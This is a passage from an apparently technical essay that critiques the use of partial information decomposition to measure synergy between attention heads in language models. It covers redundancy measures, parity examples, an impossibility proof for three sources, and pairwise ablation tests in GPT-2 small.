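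This matters for the attention heads because the target there is the pair's own next state. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that two time series behave much like the copy if each depends strongly on its own past and hardly at all on the other. According to Riedl and Rosas, the synergistic-core study used the minimum rule. We can extend that rule to two moments by defining shared information as the smallest mutual information between any source and any target. Under this definition, two independent bits that never change have 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. For two noisy but independent heads, the persistent synergy is twice the information that the less predictable head carries about its own next value.

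Middle-layer heads could therefore rank as synergistic because their activity persists from token to token and differs from that of other heads. The lack of a pattern early in training doesn't rule this out, since training could also create persistence. A researcher could check by shifting one head's series in time, which preserves each head's own persistence but breaks any link between the two heads. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing pairwise scores with those from similarly shuffled data.

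Synergy can also appear between features that the model never combines. Suppose the model computes its output from feature C alone, B is an unrelated coin flip, and A is active when exactly one of B and C is. A and B together determine the output, but neither does so alone, so they have a full bit of synergy. Yet ablating A, B or both doesn't change the output. As with the passive records of noisy parity, the statistics don't show which features the network uses.

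Pairwise scores have the opposite problem. They are all zero for balanced three-way parity, which correlation misses for the same reason. Scores for triplets would detect this interaction but miss four-way parity. Riedl and Rosas accept that the scores for attention heads measure only how common pairwise synergy is.

### Other redundancy measures

One reply is to define redundancy differently. The measure proposed in the 2012 paper gives the copy zero redundancy and so zero synergy, but it works only for two sources. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) used another measure and found that all the redundancy in the copy came from correlation between the inputs, as most people would expect. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and report no consensus on which is best.

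*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three sources, no measure can satisfy Williams and Beer's basic rules, give the intuitive answer when the target copies the sources, and keep every part nonnegative. The proof uses two independent bits and their XOR as sources, with a target that copies all three. The target contains only 2 bits of information, but each source's bit is also available from the other two sources together, which gives three separate parts of 1 bit each. These parts add up to 3 bits, so another part must be negative.

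Some researchers also defend the minimum rule's result for the copy. If the four output values had arbitrary names, each input would rule out two of them, and the inputs could rule out some of the same values. Liardi and colleagues describe the view that this overlap is real redundancy. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) distinguishes between redundancy that comes from correlated inputs and redundancy that can arise even when the inputs are independent.

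A researcher can report a range of synergy values. The minimum rule gives the highest possible redundancy, according to Riedl and Rosas, and so the highest synergy. Setting redundancy to zero gives the lowest synergy in all five rows of the table. XOR scores 1 bit at both ends, so its synergy doesn't depend on the definition, while the copy ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas advise using two measures that can disagree, and first testing the whole procedure on known cases such as copy, XOR and AND. These steps would expose the problem with the copy but wouldn't help with the sum, which has positive synergy at both ends of its range.

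### Confirmation by ablation

The other reply is that experiments can confirm what the statistics suggest. Riedl and Rosas agree that observed synergy doesn't establish a causal interaction, and they cite the ablation and fine-tuning results as the causal evidence for attention heads. But those experiments measured the total effect of changing a large group of heads. They didn't compare it with the sum of the heads' separate effects, so a group of important heads with purely additive effects could have produced the same results.

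A more direct test would ablate high-scoring pairs both separately and together, and compare their pairwise differences with those of low-scoring pairs from the same layers. In GPT-2 small, testing 1,000 pairs would take 1,145 runs per prompt: one for the intact model, 144 for the single heads and 1,000 for the pairs. If the high-scoring pairs interacted more strongly, researchers could use information scores to choose candidates with little compute, because the scores can be calculated for every pair from ordinary text generation, without any ablations.
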